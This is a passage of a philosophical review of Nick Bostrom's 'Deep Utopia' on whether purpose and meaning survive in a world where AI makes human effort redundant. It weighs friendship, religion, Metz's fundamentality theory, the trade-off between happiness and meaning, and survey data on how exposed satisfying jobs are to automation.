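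Losing pressing needs would not make quiet values stronger reasons to act, just as wider pupils don't make a star brighter. Suppose pressing needs now supply 95 units of reason to act and quiet values supply 5. Without the needs, quiet values would supply all the reasons people had, but still only 5 units. Bostrom can accept this because he claims that it would make sense to care more about quiet values, not that they would replace everything people had lost.

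### Would these purposes last?

Religion looks like one of the best sources of purpose that no machine can take over, and Bostrom suggests in EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work* that it might even become more necessary. Alexander is less confident. He supposes that people become intelligent enough to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, worship loses its basis. If one is, going to church becomes a routine way to satisfy a higher power, like doing taxes. He also asks what people would confess if they could edit out their own sinfulness.

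The comparison with taxes fits people who worship to avoid punishment, but it is less convincing for those who worship out of love or gratitude. If God exists and wants people's own devotion, God is in the position of B, and believers have a purpose they didn't invent. Certainty would remove the mystery but not that purpose. Alexander's argument is stronger if no religion is true. Some Jews who don't believe in God still fast on Yom Kippur, so parts of religious practice can survive as tradition, but prayer would be a different act if everyone knew that no one was listening.

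Purposes that people arrange for each other are weaker. Bostrom says that someone could give a friend a purpose by choosing to want the friend to do something. For example, one person might pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and edit their own brain to feel sad if necessary. Alexander finds this example gimmicky and thinks that competing in a sporting event the community cares about, such as the World Cup, would be more natural.

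Suits remarks that someone who likes running for buses could leave home late on purpose, but that this would just create a game. If a friend secretly set the runner's clock back, though, the runner really would have to hurry. By that standard, a friend's wish gives a person a natural rather than artificial purpose if the friend adopted it unasked, but not if the two arranged it together.

The reason for the wish matters too. Suppose Ben makes himself care whether Anna climbs Everest, purely to give her a reason to climb. She then climbs for his sake, and neither has any other interest in the mountain. The climb serves only to give Anna a purpose, which is also why people invented games. The bride, by contrast, wants her friend to speak because of their friendship, which would matter to them even if neither had ever worried about purpose.

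This difference also affects whether people who could edit their wishes would keep them. If Ben becomes sad, Anna can climb the mountain or Ben can edit the sadness away, and editing is quicker. The bride could edit herself to stop minding who gives the speech, but she would probably refuse, because to her that would mean caring less about her friend. People would have a reason to keep wishes that are part of a relationship they value. They might not keep them forever, and if the bride stopped minding, her friend would lose a purpose without a say in it. The grandmother's wish is safer because she can no longer change her mind, though her descendants could still edit themselves to forget her. McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor, thinks Bostrom says too little about cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. If Anna could give up that attachment, she wouldn't need Ben's arrangement.

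AI companions could weaken the fifth ring even if nobody edits their own wishes. A friend of Greenberg's told him that she would still rather talk about her problems with him than with an AI, but that this isn't true of all her friends. Bostrom expects some companions to become very compelling. He wonders whether most people's first thought, that spending time with real people would be much better, is a generational prejudice that people who grow up with companions won't share. He says he understands the "yuck" reaction and isn't advocating such a life, but he wants to know whether the reaction makes sense.

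Greenberg replies that he cares whether the one he is talking to is conscious. Bostrom suspects that people would eventually forget the question, and adds that some companions may be conscious. A conscious companion could have wishes that call for a person's own effort, so it might need people as well as replace them. But if a company designed it to want whatever keeps its owner busy, its wishes would be like Ben's, adopted to give somebody something to do.

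Old friendships are probably the safest from this competition. A bride who wants an old friend at her wedding won't accept a more charming companion instead. New friendships are more exposed because they often begin when somebody needs a lift, a babysitter or company on a bad evening, before either person cares about the other in particular. If machines always meet those needs first, people may have fewer chances to become someone a friend would miss.

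## Whether the five rings add up to a meaningful life

Preparing a wedding speech gives the bride's friend something to do for a week or two, but it doesn't follow that the friend's life is meaningful or good overall.

### Purpose, meaning and a good life

A woman training for her first marathon has a purpose in Bostrom's sense, but she might cross the finish line and still wonder what her life is for. That is a question about meaning, which is harder to define than purpose. In *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), edited by Masahiro Morioka, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz doubts that any single definition captures it. He thinks people who talk about meaning have several related ideas in mind, including purpose, reaching beyond oneself, deserving admiration and having a life that makes a good story.

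The overall value of a life includes everything that makes it worth choosing, both happiness and meaning among them. A doctor who discovers a cure but dies poor and in pain has had a meaningful life, though not a happy one. Alexander's aristocrat, with his dog and his Jane Austen novels, may be happy even if his life doesn't have much meaning.

On a subjectivist theory, a life is meaningful if the person living it finds it so, and people in a plastic world could make their lives meaningful by editing their own minds. Chace points out that such a theory could also approve a life of "brawling, stealing, over-eating, drinking and sleeping late", in the words of the legal scholar Richard Posner. Bostrom uses Metz's theory, which is a harder test for utopia because it allows that people can be wrong about whether their lives are meaningful. One Goodreads reviewer, who leans towards hedonism, suspects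 that the search for objective meaning is futile. A hedonist can stop at the first ring, but everyone else needs to know whether the rings also provide meaning.

### Does a meaningful life have to produce value?

The strongest objection to Bostrom's optimism comes from Metz's theory as Hammerton reports it:

1. One crucial ingredient of a meaningful life is an orientation towards the good that actually produces value in the world.
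2. In a post-instrumental world human effort is redundant, so people produce no value.
3. Their lives therefore lack a crucial ingredient of meaning.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that this follows from Metz's theory. But Metz's own summary of his view, which he calls the fundamentality theory, is more generous to people in utopia. He says a life is especially meaningful if the person exercises reason in a robust and sophisticated way and directs it towards the basic conditions of human existence, which are those that explain much else about human life. For example, gravity and light explain much about our environment, community explains much about a society, and character explains much about an individual.

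The theory is meant to explain why the good, the true and the beautiful all seem to matter. In a reply to the philosopher Iddo Landau, Metz gives generosity, enquiry and creativity as his examples. Kershnar, in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, quotes a longer formulation that adds a moral limit on degrading sacrifice and gives credit for opposing whatever threatens the basic conditions.

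In Morioka's volume, Metz says that engaging with these conditions can mean discovering or learning about them, protecting them, or expressing respect or appreciation for them. A person can learn about gravity without adding to what humanity knows, and can appreciate a friend's character without improving it. Metz also rejects the view that a life is meaningful just to the extent that it has good long-run consequences. So, as he states the theory, redundant people could still have some meaning in their lives.

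People in a solved world would probably have less of the kind of meaning that Metz finds in "the Einsteins and Mandelas of the world". If machines had already worked out the physics and nobody was oppressed, no one could live a life like Einstein's or Mandela's. People might also miss some of the meaning that comes from the shape of a whole life. Metz thinks a life gains meaning when its bad periods lead to good ones, as when a woman who turned to prostitution to pay for drugs later becomes a counselor and helps others avoid the same life. Someone born in a solved world might have no bad period to redeem, and it would be perverse to create one deliberately.

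Growth would be easier to achieve, at least for a while. Metz thinks a doctor who spends her whole life curing malaria would have a more meaningful life if she learned from the work and found cheaper treatments. A utopian with no patients could still understand music or other people better every decade. If Bostrom is right that interesting things run out, that improvement would eventually slow.

### What redundant people could still produce

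The claim that redundant people produce no value is doubtful. Someone who grows tomatoes in a solved world still produces tomatoes, but the world ends up with no more of them than it would have had without her, because a machine would have grown them instead.

We don't usually demand that much of a meaningful life. We still think a surgeon did something worthwhile this morning, even if a colleague would have done her operations equally well had she called in sick. But her hospital needs surgeons, even if it could have managed without her today, while a post-instrumental hospital would need none. If a better machine were available, a human surgeon who insisted on operating would be putting the patient at risk for her own sake, whereas growing tomatoes would be harmless.

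The fifth ring, sociocultural entanglement, is a better reply because it includes things that machines can't supply. When the bride wants a speech from her oldest friend, the speech is valuable and only that friend can give it. The same is true of descendants who keep a promise to their grandmother. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), applies this idea to work by strangers. He expects AI to be better than people at solving logic problems, but thinks philosophy by Hegel or a love song by Taylor Swift has a special meaning because a human made it.

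So if the fifth ring works, redundant people still produce some value. Their contribution also fits Metz's theory, since he counts socialization and community among the fundamental conditions. One can still object that they produce too little, since a wedding speech makes one afternoon better while ending a famine saves thousands of lives. But most people today never end a famine, and we don't conclude that their lives are meaningless. A utopian with close friends might have about as much meaning as many people have now, though the most meaningful lives of the past would be out of reach.

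### Encompassing transcendental purpose

In Hammerton's account, Bostrom himself replies by questioning whether producing value is necessary. A person can be oriented towards the good simply by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them, and Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough. A solved world would offer better opportunities for this than ours does, since people would have more time, sharper minds and more beauty to appreciate.

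A machine can bring a person dinner, but it can't love their friends for them. It could perhaps edit their brain to make them love their friends more, but they would still be the one doing the loving. This makes love safer from automation than most activities. But love alone may be less meaningful than love that helps. A father who adores his sick daughter but leaves all her care to others has missed something, even if the care is excellent. Bostrom could answer that the father should sit with her, but that answer relies on the fifth ring again.

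Bostrom develops the reply into a theory of his own, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to the book's definition, as quoted in a Goodreads review, a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it is encompassing for that person, the person has strong reason to embrace it, and that reason comes from outside the person's everyday existence.

In Chace's explanation, a purpose is *encompassing* if it absorbs a lot of the person's time and energy. A nun's devotion to God can be encompassing, but a resolution to floss more often is not. The reason for the purpose is *transcendental* if it comes from beyond the person's ordinary concerns, as it does for someone who devotes their life to justice for strangers. It need not be supernatural. The *purpose* is what the person's life is directed at, and requiring a strong reason for it excludes people who are merely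 obsessed with something pointless.

Chace appears to attribute this account to Metz, while Hammerton credits it to Bostrom. Hammerton is almost certainly right, because the Goodreads review quotes the definition from *Deep Utopia*, and Metz's summary of his own theory in Morioka's volume is about fundamental conditions instead. The two accounts do overlap, since Metz lists purpose and transcendence among the ideas people associate with meaning. Hammerton thinks Bostrom has combined familiar elements in a somewhat original way.

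The definition concerns the meaning of a particular person's life, so different people's lives can have different meanings. This fits a joke Chace quotes, in which Bostrom compares asking for the meaning of life to asking someone to recommend a shoe size.

The definition is hard for the rings to meet. A golfer may be absorbed in golf all day, but she took it up to have something to strive for. Artificial purposes like hers don't qualify, because the reason for them doesn't come from outside everyday life. A promise to a dead grandmother more plausibly provides an outside reason, but keeping it may take only one evening a year. Even parenthood might fall short. Chace reports that raising children would fill too little of a very long life to provide its purpose.

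A religious or cultural tradition could fill a life and also supply a reason that its members didn't invent. So could love of the good, if it shaped how a person spent their days rather than being an occasional feeling. Bostrom's theory therefore allows for meaningful lives in utopia, but many people with plenty of hobbies and friends might not have one. Their lives could still have some meaning on Metz's theory, which treats meaning as a matter of degree. On his view, each small act of friendship can add a little meaning, while Bostrom's definition requires such acts to form part of one larger purpose.

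Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals. This matters because the theories disagree about whether life in a solved world can be meaningful. Someone who thinks meaning requires making a difference will not change their mind on learning that another theory doesn't require it. Bostrom has shown that a plausible theory leaves room for meaning in a solved world, which is enough to answer anyone who says such meaning is inconceivable. Hammerton allows that Bostrom may never have intended to go deeply into the technicalities of value theory.

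### Can happiness make up for lost meaning?

Bostrom also argues that even if utopian lives were short of meaning, they would be so rich in pleasure, beauty and absorbing activity that they might still be better than ours.

Metz's separation of happiness from meaning is compatible with this reply, since he thinks each can independently make a life more worth choosing. Suppose we could score both, and the overall value of a life were *h* + *km*, where *h* is happiness, *m* is meaning, and *k* is how many points of happiness one point of meaning is worth. If a present-day life scores 10 for happiness and 5 for meaning, and a utopian life scores 1,000 and 1, the utopian life is better as long as *k* is below 247.5. The numbers are invented, but they show why the reply is tempting, because if the bliss is great enough, a person would have to give meaning enormous weight to turn it down.

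Adding up the points works only if more happiness can always compensate for less meaning. But perhaps a life with too little meaning can't be good, however pleasant it is, just as adding sugar to a meal with no protein doesn't make it nourishing. In that case, the utopian's 1,000 points wouldn't make up for too little meaning.

Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests the compensation without defending any account of how to weigh different sources of value against each other. We would need such an account to know whether the compensation is worth it. Ordinary choices give some guidance. A hospice nurse may leave for a duller job with better hours, and a banker may give up a large salary to teach. People evidently don't give absolute priority either to meaning or to the goods they trade for it. But these trades are small, so we can learn little from them about swapping most of the meaning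 in a life for a thousand years of bliss.

Morioka would reject the whole calculation. He thinks the central question is whether a person finds their own life meaningful as it is now, which has a yes-or-no answer and allows no comparisons. Metz replies that this is like asking whether someone has a headache, a useful question but not the only one, and he readily judges Einstein's life more meaningful than his own. Such rankings seem reasonable, but they don't provide a value for *k*.

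Hammerton also regrets the lack of a conventional conclusion. Readers could have judged better for themselves if Bostrom had said how much loss of meaning he would accept.

### Does meaning depend on work?

The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues in the journal *Humanology* that Bostrom has missed a more basic point, which is that meaning and values in human life are intrinsically tied to work. He says work has traditionally been a way for people to realize themselves, and that a world run by autonomous machines could therefore leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas.

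If "work" means paid employment, Bostrom's proposed leisure culture is a good answer, and Hammerton reports that Bostrom supports it with historical precedents. Bostrom also hopes that leisure would help people develop their virtues, not just pass the time. McCluskey adds that Bostrom cites retirement and the end of child labor as forms of unemployment that we don't regard as failures.

Another reviewer on Goodreads objects that children, aristocrats and retirees all live in a wider system where other people work. A retired teacher can look back on her career and babysit while her daughter is at the office. Her example shows that a person can live well after leaving a job, but not that people could live well in a society where nobody had ever had a job.

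Survey data on jobs provide mixed evidence on Agatonović's argument. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared how people rate their occupations with how exposed those occupations are to automation. The ratings come from 2.7 million people who completed a survey by the pay-data company Payscale between June 2013 and June 2015. For each occupation, the researchers averaged the share of workers who said they were fairly or extremely satisfied and the share who said their work made the world a better place.

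They then matched this index to two estimates of exposure for the same 417 occupations. The 2013 estimate was the probability that computers could take over the occupation. The 2023 estimate was the share of the occupation's tasks that a language model with suitable software could help a person complete in half the time or less, without loss of quality.

With the 2013 estimates, the regression coefficient was −0.166. The predicted score fell from about 70 percent for an occupation with no exposure to 53 percent for one with full exposure, and exposure accounted for about 27 percent of the variation between occupations. With the 2023 estimates, the coefficient was +0.046. The predicted score rose from about 60 to 64 percent, but exposure accounted for only 1 percent of the variation. Earlier automation seemed to threaten mainly the jobs people liked least, while language models threaten satisfying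 and unsatisfying jobs about equally.

This makes Agatonović's worry more pressing, because AI could take work that people would be sorry to lose, such as the teaching and therapy that O'Neill and colleagues mention. But the data are also evidence against an intrinsic link between meaning and work, since some jobs score much lower than others. The index is limited because it mixes satisfaction with meaning and its ratings are much older than the language models.

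The question about making the world a better place measures whether workers think they produce value, the ingredient utopians would lack according to the objection from Metz's theory. If "work" means effort that other people need, rather than employment, Agatonović's criticism is a version of that objection, and only the fifth ring answers it, since hobbies don't.

O'Neill and colleagues would prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, partly to avoid a "meaning vacuum". They suggest paying people to do socially valuable work such as teaching, mental health support and restoring the environment. That makes sense while society needs the work. In a post-instrumental world, guaranteeing jobs would be more like Suits's Utopians banning the computers so that they could keep building houses.

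The need for human work may last a long time. Cowen expects people to be "drenched in meaning" for the foreseeable future because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI, and he notes that distributing electricity across the United States took about 40 years. But Bostrom is asking about life in a solved world, after that rebuilding is done.

### Does purpose matter so much?

Agatonović thinks people would lose more meaning than Bostrom admits, but McCluskey suspects they might lose less. Chapman, writing about a good AI future in general, also doubts that much meaning would disappear.

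McCluskey thinks Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose provide a stronger argument than the book's main arguments. If the need for purpose is a habit of some cultures, people could outgrow it, and the rings would have less to defend.

Chapman makes a similar case about hope, which some people fear we would lose if AI satisfied every desire and left us nothing to look forward to. He calls hope a "dysfunctional ploy" because it leads people to place meaning in an imagined future and overlook what is in front of them. He thinks meaning exists only here and now, so losing hope might even do us good. He expects some meanings to fade, as they always have, and new ones to replace them.

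Chapman says work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many people enjoy the companionship more than the job itself. He imagines an improved village life that would keep the companionship and remove the tedium. The Payscale figures don't support him very well, since the average score across occupations was above 59 percent. But the index includes satisfaction, so it can't show how many people find their work meaningful.

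Chapman is right that people can miss the present by living for the future. But much of what we do now matters because of what comes next. A man changing the dressing on his wife's wound finds it meaningful partly because it will help her heal, and changing it would be a different act if it had no effect. He could still hold her hand, and perhaps Chapman would say that this was always the important part. In any case, the fear that people would have nothing to hope for is exaggerated, because people with no practical needs could still look forward to a concert or a friend's visit.

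The Buddhist example also supports Bostrom less than McCluskey suggests. In Morioka's volume, Christopher Ketcham describes an early Buddhist ideal of a person who no longer craves meaning for themselves. Metz replies that his theory doesn't require people to seek meaning as such, and that the most meaningful lives may belong to people too absorbed in something else to think about meaning. Such a person could give up the wish to be needed without distress. But Ketcham's enlightened person turns their attention to other people and acts for their sake. In a solved world, nobody would be hungry or ill, though somebody might still want this person's company.
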